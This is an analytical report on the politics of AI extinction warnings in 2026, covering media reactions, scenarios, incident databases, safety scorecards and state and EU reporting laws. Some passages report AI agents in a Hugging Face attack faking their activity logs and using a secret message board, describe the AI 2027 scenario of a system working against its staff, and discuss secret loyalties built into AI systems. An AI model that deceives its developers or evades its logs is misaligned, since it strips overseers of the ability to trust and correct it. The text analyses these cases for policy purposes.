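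Coxon's resignation announcement had 173 million views by 25 September, according to Johnston's *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026). Jan Leike's post drew 6.1 million when he left OpenAI in 2024 with a very similar complaint. Within about two days of Coxon's resignation, the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Soon afterwards, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, all supported slowing or pacing development.

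Less than a year earlier, Trippenbach and colleagues had concluded that extinction messages did not mobilise people for long, and such messages had come last in their MaxDiff test. Coxon's warning was more concrete than most, with a date, two accused companies and a young man who had given up his job. The episode shows that an extinction warning like this can win enormous attention, but it is too early to tell from the first few weeks' reaction whether people will stay mobilised.

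Lichtenberg thinks the timing also helped. When the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about the same danger, data centres were not yet a political issue. By the time Coxon resigned, most Americans opposed having one nearby, and many already distrusted the companies that build them. If this explanation is right, concern about present harms made people more receptive to the extinction warning, so it is hard to argue that the two concerns simply compete.

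Lichtenberg's other explanation is an *availability cascade*, a term from Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein. People find a claim more plausible the more often they hear it, so they repeat it, and others hear it more often. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of views is weak evidence of whether Coxon was right.

### The backlash

Opposition formed quickly. President Trump posted that fears of AI "taking over the World" were "a HOAX", and on 22 September he told the United Nations that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control" for AI. The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria. Everyone else loses* shaped the tone of much criticism from the right. In *The death of humanity*, published in Fortune, Messer (2026) wrote that everyone promoting the extinction story was "selling you something". Ball, in *We're all going to die,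 but not from AI*, blamed the AI industry for imposing the story on the public.

Johnston tried to find out who was behind the hostile posts on X. He used keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 of them and sorted them into nine lines of attack. One was that effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with close links to AI safety, is a "doomer cult", and another tied AI safety to the "woke left". All nine surged right after Coxon's resignation. Many of the most active accounts had links to the White House, the AI industry or political groups that the industry supports.

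Johnston chose accounts that were already promoting these attacks, so his analysis can't show how common ties to the industry are among sceptics in general. Some of the busiest critics had no known ties. He also acknowledges that well-funded groups promote warnings about AI risk.

This quarrel may have distracted from structural risks at least as much as the warnings themselves did. Both sides focused heavily on who was funding whom. Someone who followed it closely could learn a lot about philanthropists and lobbying groups without hearing of a single decision about oversight that a company or a minister could reverse.

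### Motives and effects

In *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, the technology journalist Brian Merchant (2026) tells readers to worry less about AI than about the people and corporations that profit from it. He calls warnings "doom marketing" when they impress investors and customers with a product's power. But he thinks the idea of extinction may help the movement against big technology companies, because people who hear it already know about those companies' other conduct.

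Twelve days later, in *The AI extinction narrative is winning out*, Merchant (2026) was more pessimistic. He contends that the extinction story was displacing Trump's account of AI as an instrument of American power, and that it left Anthropic and OpenAI well placed to profit. In *Behind the AI ‘Extinction’ Power Bid*, Ahmed (2026) describes one way this could work, in which leading firms cite unproven dangers to justify restrictions on smaller rivals while seeking more influence over regulation. Extinction warnings could then increase the concentration of power even if they did not distract from it.

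In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) rejects the idea that the warnings are a corporate scheme. He points out that many people with no stake in the companies share the fear. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Company leaders gave the same warnings even before they had companies to promote. Amodei was debating the dangers of superintelligence in 2013, when he didn't work in technology. Alexander also thinks such a plot would be "incredibly dumb", and Lennard's own article offers him some support, since it mentions that AI stocks had recently fallen.

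Alexander's evidence is strong against the claim that executives invented the danger to sell products, but much weaker against the distraction argument, because a sincere warning can distract people just as a cynical one can. Lennard says the effect is the same whatever the executives believe. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), calls extinction a fantasy that draws attention away from real damage, but he doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say.

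The day after Seymour's article, the same socialist magazine, Jacobin, published a reply to this kind of criticism, Leigh Phillips's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026). Phillips agrees that many past predictions of doom were wrong and that some criticism is *criti-hype*, the scholar Lee Vinsel's term for criticism that exaggerates a technology's power and so helps the companies selling it. But he points out that there is a real wolf in the story of the boy who cried wolf, and that the false alarms made people slower to respond to it. Some of those now raising the alarm have no obvious reason to promote AI companies, and Phillips cites Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, who has warned of danger to the banking system. Phillips wants organised labour and state regulation to confront both kinds of risk.

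Grossman's *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future* (2026) is closer to the critics' view. He accepts that existential risk deserves some attention, but thinks apocalyptic scenarios give opponents of ordinary regulation a convenient distraction. In his view, many harms come from people who overestimate what AI can do. He writes that the US military relied too heavily on AI to choose targets in Iran and bombed an elementary school, killing more than 100 children. He also cites Israeli officers who said they felt morally absolved of killing civilians because the machine had chosen the target.

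The officers' testimony is an example of people blaming a machine when no AI had gone rogue. The software was doing the job its users had given it, yet they felt that the choice was no longer theirs. Companies and officials can therefore avoid blame this way even if nobody mentions extinction.

### Whether other concerns lost attention

The best evidence on whether extinction warnings divert institutions from other AI harms predates 2026. Swoboda and colleagues examined laws, funding and internet searches in the years after the 2023 warnings. In 2024, California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. Organisations working on AI ethics continued to receive funding, and searches for AI ethics and related harms held steady or rose. The researchers conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, though they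 accept some trade-offs are possible. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023.

Their evidence makes a large diversion unlikely in those years, but it can't rule out a smaller one. Interest in AI ethics might have grown faster if nobody had mentioned extinction. The warnings of 2023 also reached far fewer people than Coxon's did.

There seems to be no content analysis of autumn 2026 coverage that would settle the matter. A useful one would count stories about extinction and stories about subjects such as audits, government contracts and market power in the same news outlets, before and after 8 September. It would need to report the number of stories as well as their share, because if AI coverage doubled, stories about audits could increase in number while their share fell.

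Polls provide partial evidence. Johnston cites Blue Rose Research's finding that AI's salience to the public rose more in one week of September than in the whole previous year. That would mean more attention for AI risks overall, but it doesn't show how people divided that attention among them. In the October poll for ABC News, nearly twice as many Americans saw a high risk of people becoming unable to make decisions without AI as saw a high risk of extinction. So even after a month of extinction coverage, extinction was the less common worry of the two. Without August answers to the same questions, we can't tell whether either share had changed.

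Some writers used the extinction debate to raise structural questions. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* asks why society gives private companies so much power over the future. Garrison Lovely, in Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), argues that managing existential risks will require people to take on the industry's concentrated power. Sanders proposed public ownership of half of AI companies' stock before he proposed banning superintelligence, so at least one prominent politician has acted on both kinds of concern.

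A slowdown could help or harm outside oversight depending on who runs it. To enforce a public limit on AI development, inspectors would need to see what companies were training, which would give outsiders more access than they have now. If the largest companies agreed on the terms privately with the government, they might get the protection from rivals that Ahmed describes. Trump had already met AI executives at the White House on 29 September. A photograph of the event in Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?* shows Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, beside him as they briefed the press.

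## Scenarios, failure records and legal duties as ways to make risks specific

Anyone who wants to enforce a limit on AI development has to decide which company must do what, and by when. Critics of the industry have to make similar decisions to turn a general worry into a demand. Some write scenarios about a decision that could go either way. Others keep records of past failures and name the companies involved. Legislators can go further and make a company responsible for a task in advance, so that people can tell who neglected it.

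### Stories with roles and dates

In November 2017, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell released *Slaughterbots*, a film of about eight minutes. In the film, a chief executive shows an audience a palm-sized drone that can recognise a face and kill with a small explosive charge. Unknown attackers then use these drones to murder senators from one party and students who had shared a video about corruption. The film quickly drew more than two million views, and its makers showed it at a United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons in Geneva.

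The film has a memorable image, victims and a manufacturer, but it never identifies the killers. Viewers can make demands only of the governments that could ban the weapons, and UN talks had not produced a treaty by the end of 2025. The film may still have had an effect, since a treaty needs the consent of the states that want the weapons. Paul Scharre, who studies military technology, objected at the time that simple defences would stop such drones. Russell and three colleagues published a reply, so part of the debate was about how well the fictional machines would work.

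Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors published *AI 2027*, the best-known recent AI scenario, in April 2025. It follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, month by month as its AI systems take over its research. In the autumn of 2027, staff find evidence that the latest system is working against them, and somebody leaks the evidence to the press. A small committee of executives and officials must then vote on whether to keep using the system. In one ending, the committee carries on and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. Humanity survives in the other ending, where the committee slows down, but a handful of people control the most powerful technology in history.

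*AI 2027* has two endings, in which the same people make different choices and get different results. This gives readers a decision that someone could change, which is the fourth link in the chain from worry to demand. This kind of counterfactual makes it easier to hold an actor responsible.

Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, also from 2025, does something similar for power concentration. It names leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to stage a coup with the help of advanced AI. It also describes three ways AI could make a coup easier. Leaders could have an AI workforce loyal only to them. Someone could build secret loyalties into systems that other people rely on. Or a few people could have exclusive access to the AI systems best at planning, hacking and designing weapons.

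Each of these identifies a decision that an outsider could ask about. Suppose an army buys drones that obey the president's orders, even illegal ones that soldiers might have refused. A legislator who has read Forethought can ask who wrote that rule into the drones' software and demand a different rule.

| | *Slaughterbots* | *AI 2027* | *AI-enabled coups* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | A manufacturer and unknown attackers | A company's leaders, officials and an AI system | Company leaders, heads of state and military officials |
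| Decision that could change | Whether governments ban the weapons | Whether to keep using a suspect system | Whom AI systems obey, and who has access to them |
| Date | Near future | Mostly 2025 to 2027 | None |
| Likely demand | A treaty | A slowdown and closer supervision | Rules against loyalty to one person, and audits for hidden loyalties |

A drawback of Forethought's approach is that readers who learn to watch for a coup may not see a problem when nobody is attempting one. A coup is an event with a culprit, whereas much of the power concentration so far has come from tax breaks, investments and lawful contracts.

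### What scenarios achieve

In its first few weeks, *AI 2027* drew almost a million visitors to its website, and 166,000 people watched one interview about it, according to the AI Futures Project, the group that published it. The group's researchers appeared on the *New York Times* podcast *Hard Fork* and with the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, and gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI. Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*.

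These figures measure attention, the first link, but not whether readers then held anyone responsible or asked for anything. No experiment seems to have tested those effects. The closest evidence is Ward's experiment on short stories about AI risks, in which an invented case about a nerve agent was the most compelling. That suggests a writer can make a hypothetical harm vivid, but the participants only rated their concern.

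The best-established objection to scenarios is that adding detail makes a story more convincing but less probable. The chance that two events both happen can't be higher than the chance of either one. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the previous ones have, the chance of the whole sequence is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Readers who find every step plausible may find the ending plausible too.

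In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 professional forecasters at a conference for what they called the *conjunction fallacy*, the error of rating a combination of events as more likely than one of its parts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then suspend relations. The second group's typical estimate was 0.47%, compared with 0.14% for the first, even though the first question covered a suspension for any reason, including an invasion of Poland. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break, much as a leaked memo or a committee vote gives readers a reason for what follows in *AI 2027*.

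A scenario describes only one way that people could lose control of AI, and the chance of losing control is the combined chance of all the ways it could happen. The danger can therefore be large even if any single scenario is unlikely, and readers can't judge it by how coherent one story is.

The other common objection is about dates. A date makes a warning urgent and easy to check. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that concrete predictions "make it possible to evaluate years later who was right". Many sceptics also accepted the AI Futures Project's invitation to bet against its forecast.

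People may treat a missed date as proof that there was never any danger. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, hedged from the start by subtitling his Astral Codex Ten announcement, *Introducing AI 2027*, "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". He praises Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast but admits that it had misses. It put American limits on chip exports to China in mid-2024, although they came in late 2022, and it predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda that hadn't appeared. Most of the decisive events in *AI 2027* are set in 2027, so nobody can yet say how accurate it is.

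Even a correct date can draw attention away from responsibility. jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* describes debate over whether the predictions were plausible as one of the two main kinds of response to *AI 2027*. That debate is reasonable, but people can argue about whether superintelligence will arrive in 2027 or 2035 without discussing what any company should do differently this year. The story's company, OpenBrain, is also invented, so a reader who wants to make a demand has to decide which real company it resembles.

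### The climate precedent

Records of failures avoid this difficulty because they involve real companies and harms. The most influential example comes from climate change, another harm that seemed to have no particular culprit.

In 2014, the geographer Richard Heede published a study that assigned emissions to the organisations that had produced the fuel. He used company reports and other records to find how much coal, oil, gas and cement each large producer had made, in some cases back to the nineteenth century. He subtracted the part that people don't burn, such as oil that goes into plastics or asphalt, and multiplied the rest by the carbon dioxide released per unit. Then he added emissions from the producers' own operations, such as gas they flared or let escape.

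Suppose a company pumped 100 million barrels of oil in a year, and 8% of it went into products like plastics. Burning a barrel releases about 0.43 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so Heede's method would assign the company about 40 million tonnes for the other 92 million barrels, plus the emissions from its own wells and refineries.

He found that 90 producers accounted for 63% of the world's industrial carbon dioxide and methane emissions between 1751 and 2010. Fifty were investor-owned companies, 31 were state-owned companies, and nine were governments that ran the industry directly. Chevron had the largest share at 3.5%, followed by ExxonMobil at 3.2%. About half of the emissions attributed to the 90 producers had occurred since 1986, by which time scientists were warning about climate change. The list became known as the *Carbon Majors*.

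Lawyers soon used the percentages. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer, lived below a glacial lake that threatened to flood his town. In 2015, he sued the German energy company RWE for roughly €17,000. This was 0.47% of the cost of protecting the town, matching the share of emissions the study had assigned to RWE. A German appeals court rejected the claim in 2025 because it found the danger to his house too small, but it accepted that a large emitter could in principle be liable for damage on the other side of the world. In the Philippines, campaigners used the list in a petition to the national human rights commission, which investigated 47 of the companies.

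The obvious objection to blaming an oil company is that most of the emissions assigned to it come from other people's cars, power stations and furnaces, and those people benefited from burning the fuel. A federal judge in California made this point in 2018 when he dismissed lawsuits by San Francisco and Oakland, though an appeals court later set his decision aside on other grounds. Heede's percentages can't resolve this disagreement, because he chose to count carbon where companies extract it. Someone could use the same figures to assign it to drivers or countries.

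The percentages establish only the second link, who contributed and how much. To argue that the companies did wrong, campaigners relied on internal documents showing that some companies had understood the danger and publicly cast doubt on it. In Malle and colleagues' terms for blame, the list established cause, and the documents showed that these companies knew enough to have acted differently.

AI harms have no common unit like the tonne of carbon dioxide used for emissions. A researcher could count chips, users or government contracts, but nobody knows how to add up the harm from a forged video, a misleading chatbot and a failing local newspaper, or how to attribute 3% of the loss of shared truth to one company. People who keep records of AI failures have mostly counted events instead.

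### Lists of incidents

The engineer Sean McGregor and the nonprofit Partnership on AI launched the AI Incident Database in 2020, borrowing an idea from aviation, where engineers study past crashes to prevent new ones. The database's editors collect reports of events in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. They record who built the system, who deployed it and whom it harmed. The fatal Uber crash is one of the earliest entries.

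Each entry helps with the third link by attaching names to an event that readers might otherwise attribute to "AI". It records the developer and the deployer separately, which is useful because the law often hasn't settled which of them should be held responsible. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the same uncertainty about whether AI developers or their customers should be accountable.

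A little evidence suggests that reading such a list changes people's views. Researchers had students in a university course on AI ethics explore the database. They reported that it gave the students a better sense of how common and severe the harms were, and made them feel that companies needed more oversight. The study was small and the students had chosen the subject, so it is weak evidence of how the public would respond.

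The totals are harder to interpret. Stanford researchers counted 233 incidents for 2024, 56% more than the year before. But many more people were using AI and more reporters were covering it, so the number could have risen even if each system had become safer. Road safety agencies can divide crashes by miles driven, but nobody has a comparable measure of AI use.

### What a list of incidents leaves out

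An incident has to happen at a particular time, and someone has to notice it. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's welfare agency used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to demand money from hundreds of thousands of people who often did not owe it. The scheme is in the database and looks like a clear case of weak oversight, but it became an incident only after recipients complained, lawyers sued and journalists investigated. A public inquiry later named ministers and officials who had ignored warnings.

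Suppose that another agency automates its decisions in the same way and makes few mistakes. Over ten years it dismisses the staff who understood the rules, until no one can tell whether the software is wrong. That agency has lost more oversight than the Australian agency had, but there is nothing to enter in the database. The first entry might come years later, when a bad update stops a million payments, and it would carry the date of the update.

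The database's editors partly address this problem with a separate category, *issues*, for harms that people warn about but nobody has yet detected. Issues are less persuasive than incidents because they have no victim and no date on which something went wrong. Gradual disempowerment would stay in this category for as long as people could still do something about it.

Readers of an incident list may also conclude that a system with no recorded incidents is safe. This mistake is familiar in industrial safety, where a company may have few minor injuries right up to an explosion. If a list includes many chatbots and self-driving cars but no government ministries, readers may assume that the ministries' use of AI is safe.

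### Grades and broken promises

Scorecards cover some of what incident lists miss, because reviewers can grade a company on its rules before anything goes wrong. In the summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies from A to F in six areas, using 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

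A grade such as C+ is easy to remember and applies to one company. The index also attaches recommendations to each grade, some of them close to demands. It calls for OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding the company's Safety Advisory Group, for example, and notes that it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without senior executives' approval. Each company could fix its own problem with one decision.

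The index's most important finding on the erosion of oversight is that, by June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause development if their systems came close to certain dangers. Some had made the pledge depend on what competitors did. A single change like this is easy to miss, but listing all four together makes them look like a trend and shows which company made each change.

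Smaller groups follow such changes as they happen. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised that by February 2025 they would publish plans for managing severe risks. The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, built a public tracker to show which of them had done so, and keeps a log of edits to companies' safety policies. Such a tracker can show when each step of a gradual retreat happened. It can't record a broken promise by a company that made none, whereas the *AI Safety Index* can fail that company for having no plan.

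It is hard to tell whether the grades change anything. In the December 2025 edition, five leading companies answered the institute's survey for the first time. In *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, Cumming (2025) called this a win for transparency. Companies that care about a grade have a reason to answer, but the four retreats from pause pledges happened while the same companies were being graded. The institute also found that five companies had published or updated fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached, so the law may explain that improvement better than the grades do.

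The grades are also judgements by people with known views. The institute has campaigned for a pause in AI development, the panel includes Russell, who helped make *Slaughterbots*, and at least two of the other reviewers founded campaign groups. That doesn't make the grades wrong, and the reviewers had the same evidence for every company. But the institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers can't check whether the campaigners graded more harshly than the others. The evidence also only runs to 3 June, before the attack on Hugging Face.

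The best grade any company received for preparing for the most extreme risks was a D+, according to the Future of Life Institute's two-page summary. When nearly every company does badly, a scorecard is closer to a criticism of the whole industry than of any one company.

### Making someone responsible in advance

Unlike a bad grade, which a company can ignore, a missed legal deadline may lead to a fine. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act all require developers of the most advanced models to publish or document how they manage severe risks, and to report certain incidents to an authority. Brookings describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary promises into something the public can monitor and enforce.

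These duties address the third and fourth links together. Someone who thinks oversight is weakening can ask whether a particular company filed its report by a particular day, instead of having to prove a trend or show that anyone was hurt. The company had a duty to file the report and could have done so, and Malle and colleagues say observers look for both when a harm is unintentional.

The main legal terms differ a good deal by jurisdiction. McGuireWoods (2025) sets out California's deadlines, DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains New York's amended law, and Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) lists the European Commission's new powers.

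| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act, general-purpose models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Without undue delay |
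| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million at first, then up to $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who enforces it | The attorney general | A new state office and the attorney general | The European Commission |

Both American laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and their heaviest duties fall only on developers with annual revenue of at least about $500 million. A million-dollar penalty is trivial for a company of that size, so its value lies mostly in the public finding that the company broke the law.

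New York will also publish a list of the large developers that have registered, and can charge a company $1,000 for each day it fails to register. A company's absence from that list would be an unusually clear example of a specific failure, since anyone could see it. The state opened registration on 10 November, and a week later its attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). The new oversight office made its first full-time hire only in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*), so it will start with very little experience.

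### An attack that nobody had to report

The attack on Hugging Face was the first serious test of California's law. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why some incidents need not be reported. California, New York and Illinois define a *critical safety incident* identically, with four categories. Three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to a catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased.

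The attack might have met some of these conditions. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. Mission Local later reported that outside investigators had found that agents faked parts of their own activity logs, which makes deception much easier to argue. But a lawyer would still have to show that the attack revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, although it injured nobody and cost relatively little. Arnold and Llerena point out that this is backwards, because officials need a report to find out how serious an incident is, but the law requires the company to know that before it reports.

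A high threshold can even help a company defend itself. The law lets OpenAI answer critics who say it ought to have warned the state in May, when it first detected irregular activity. The company can reply that the state has looked at the matter and no report was due. A legal duty makes it clear whom to blame for a breach, but it may also lead people to think that whatever it doesn't cover is acceptable.

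The gap did give campaigners a specific demand. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI itself had asked the state to strengthen the law, which it had opposed. In September, Governor Newsom told state agencies to develop new safety plans. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes his order as reviving parts of SB 1047, a bill he vetoed in 2024 that would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. The bill's author, Scott Wiener, told Mission Local that it would have covered the attack. He was running for Congress and had an obvious interest in saying so, but the audits, at least, would have been required whether or not an incident occurred.

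### Holding companies to their own plans

SB 53 also requires each large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. A company that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" faces a penalty, according to the text in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code* (2026).

The Midas Project made the first known accusation under this rule in February 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework called for extra safeguards against a model that deceives its developers or sabotages their work. Midas argued that a "high" rating triggered these safeguards, but OpenAI had not applied them. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the company replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long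 periods, and that this one couldn't. OpenAI conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test of such independence.

This case is about as concrete as an AI risk can get, involving one company, one product, one sentence in a document and a week in which OpenAI could have waited. But few people outside the field would follow the dispute, which is about the meaning of a phrase in a plan the company wrote for itself. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. He has since announced one into the Hugging Face attack.

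The rule gives companies a reason to write plans too vague to break. A promise to pause when a test score passes 50% is easier to enforce than a promise to take "appropriate measures". The *AI Safety Index* found that frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, though it can't show that the law was the reason. New York will at least require a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company could still abandon a safeguard, but there would be a public record of which company did so and when.

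### Enforcement in Europe

The European Commission has stronger powers than either state. It can evaluate a model, order the developer to reduce risks and, in extreme cases, take the model off the market. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said it was "high time" for companies to get their advanced models under control and mentioned a recall as a possibility (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

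The Commission had taken more modest steps by then. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that it sent its first formal requests on 24 August. OpenAI filed a serious incident report, though Hennis (2026) thinks the law may not have required it (*OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*). In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the summer's break-ins as the first real test of the rules. By early December, neither the Commission nor California appeared to have announced a penalty.

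It is too early to call this a failure. The Commission's powers were four months old, and regulators usually ask questions before they fine anyone. But rules that have never led to a penalty are still unproven as a way to hold a company responsible. California's SB 53 was meant to make compliance visible, yet at the August hearing there, the legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

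### Who can read the reports

Most of these reports go to officials, not the public, which is part of the difficulty. New York's incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). From 2027, California will publish a yearly summary with the companies' names removed, and New York's version will follow in 2028. California's summary must also leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack. Every three months, large developers send California a summary of the risks from their internal use of AI, but they can propose a different schedule under a clause quoted in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

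A journalist could therefore learn that developers had reported seven incidents in a year without learning which developers had reported them. That would turn specific failures back into a diffuse statistic.

There is a respectable reason to keep incident reports confidential. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws while AI is changing too quickly for detailed rules. Engineers are more likely to report a fault honestly if the report won't be made public, and Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies submit some information anonymously so that the most careful ones aren't put at a disadvantage for looking for problems. Legislators therefore face a trade-off between learning more about failures and telling the public which companies had them. They could do some of both, for example by keeping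 the details of an incident private but publishing the name of any company that missed a deadline.

Information can also come from whistleblowers. According to Latham & Watkins, SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers or violations only if their job is to assess, manage or address critical safety incidents. A researcher on another team who sees agents using a secret message board may not qualify. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes this narrow scope to late amendments. The EU's AI Act relies on Europe's general whistleblower directive. DWT's summary of the RAISE Act includes no such protection, although New York's ordinary labour law covers some employees who report dangers to the public.

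The state laws may not last in their present form. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus among states that developers should publish safety frameworks. But the federal government has opposed state regulation of advanced AI, and DWT's lawyers think the California and New York laws could be prime targets for a legal challenge. If a court struck them down, critics would lose both the reports and the deadlines.

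All of these duties fall on the companies that build the largest models. A benefits agency that buys software from one of them and then dismisses its caseworkers is not a frontier developer, so it has nothing to file under SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Legislators could give the agency a duty too, such as filing a yearly statement, signed by an official, of how many decisions people reviewed and how many they overturned. If the number of reviews fell from 10,000 to 40, the official would have to report it.

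## Companies, donors and data centres as campaign targets

Legislators are more likely to impose duties like these if voters will punish them for refusing. In 2025 and 2026, American campaigners tried to build that pressure by directing public worry about AI at large technology companies and fighting them over data centres.

### AI safety as a contest with corporate power

Guardrails Alliance is a *super PAC*, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Constantin (2026) reports in *Guardrails Alliance* that the group launched in June 2026 with $5 million from technology workers and unions, to counter more than $100 million of industry money. One of its senior advisers, who had managed Zohran Mamdani's general election campaign for mayor of New York, set out a strategy in November in *I was Zohran’s campaign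 manager*, posted on the forum LessWrong under the name themayadecline (2026).

The adviser expects AI companies to fight any rule strong enough to reduce existential risk, such as a pause in developing the most advanced models, because it would cost them money. Rules to stop AI from denying people health benefits, or to keep chatbots out of schools, would also cost these companies money, so people who want any of these rules share an opponent. A researcher who fears extinction therefore has a practical reason to work with a teachers' union. The adviser counts both OpenAI and Anthropic as opponents, and argues that Anthropic's stock market listing has made profit its main incentive.

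*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the camps in AI politics, calls such campaigners AI populists. They think the problem is who controls AI, not the technology itself. Their strategy gives concentrated power a culprit, which it usually lacks. But strict rules don't always hurt companies. In Ahmed's account of the extinction debate, leading firms welcome restrictions that burden smaller rivals. And when a benefits agency dismisses its caseworkers, its officials made that decision, even if a technology company sold them the software.

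In October, Guardrails Action threatened candidates with "active, mobilized opposition" unless they committed to safety regulation, according to *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026). Guardrails Alliance itself campaigned against five candidates in the general election, and all five lost, including one Democrat, Jimmy Gomez of California. Gage advises caution about this record, because most of the five were Republicans in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats.

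### Refusing the industry's money

Another group, Humans First, asked politicians to sign a pledge to refuse money from "Big AI", a list of 11 companies that includes Palantir, Anthropic, OpenAI and X, and from anyone who has invested more than $150 million in them. Spitfire News described a town hall that the group held in a Manhattan church in March 2026, one of at least nine that month. The audience of more than fifty seemed to lean left. Joe Allen, a Trump voter who had left Steve Bannon's *War Room* podcast to help start the group, sat at the back.

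The pledge turns a vague complaint about influence into a decision that one politician can make. A voter can ask her representative whether he has signed, and can check his donations afterwards. But a politician can't refuse money that a super PAC spends on its own advertisements, so he could keep the pledge and still win with the help of millions of dollars from an AI company.

The coalition had trouble agreeing on remedies. Nearly everyone in the church raised a hand when asked if mass surveillance worried them. Humans First was supporting a Florida bill that would require a parent's permission before a child could open an account with a companion chatbot. Enforcing it would probably require companies to check every user's age, and adults might have to upload identity documents. A law aimed at a widely disliked product could therefore add to the surveillance the audience feared.

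### The campaign against Alex Bores

The AI industry gave its critics an opponent to campaign against in August 2025, when Leading the Future launched with about $100 million. This super PAC network wants light regulation and a single set of national rules. Its largest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of its early targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan.

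Bores used the attack in his own campaign. *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes his team's claim that the network had pledged $10 million to beat him and wanted to "make an example" of him. The post complains that the attack ads did not mention AI safety. They criticised Bores for working at Palantir, whose software immigration officers use, even though a Palantir founder was helping to pay for the ads. Bores replied that he had quit because of Palantir's immigration work.

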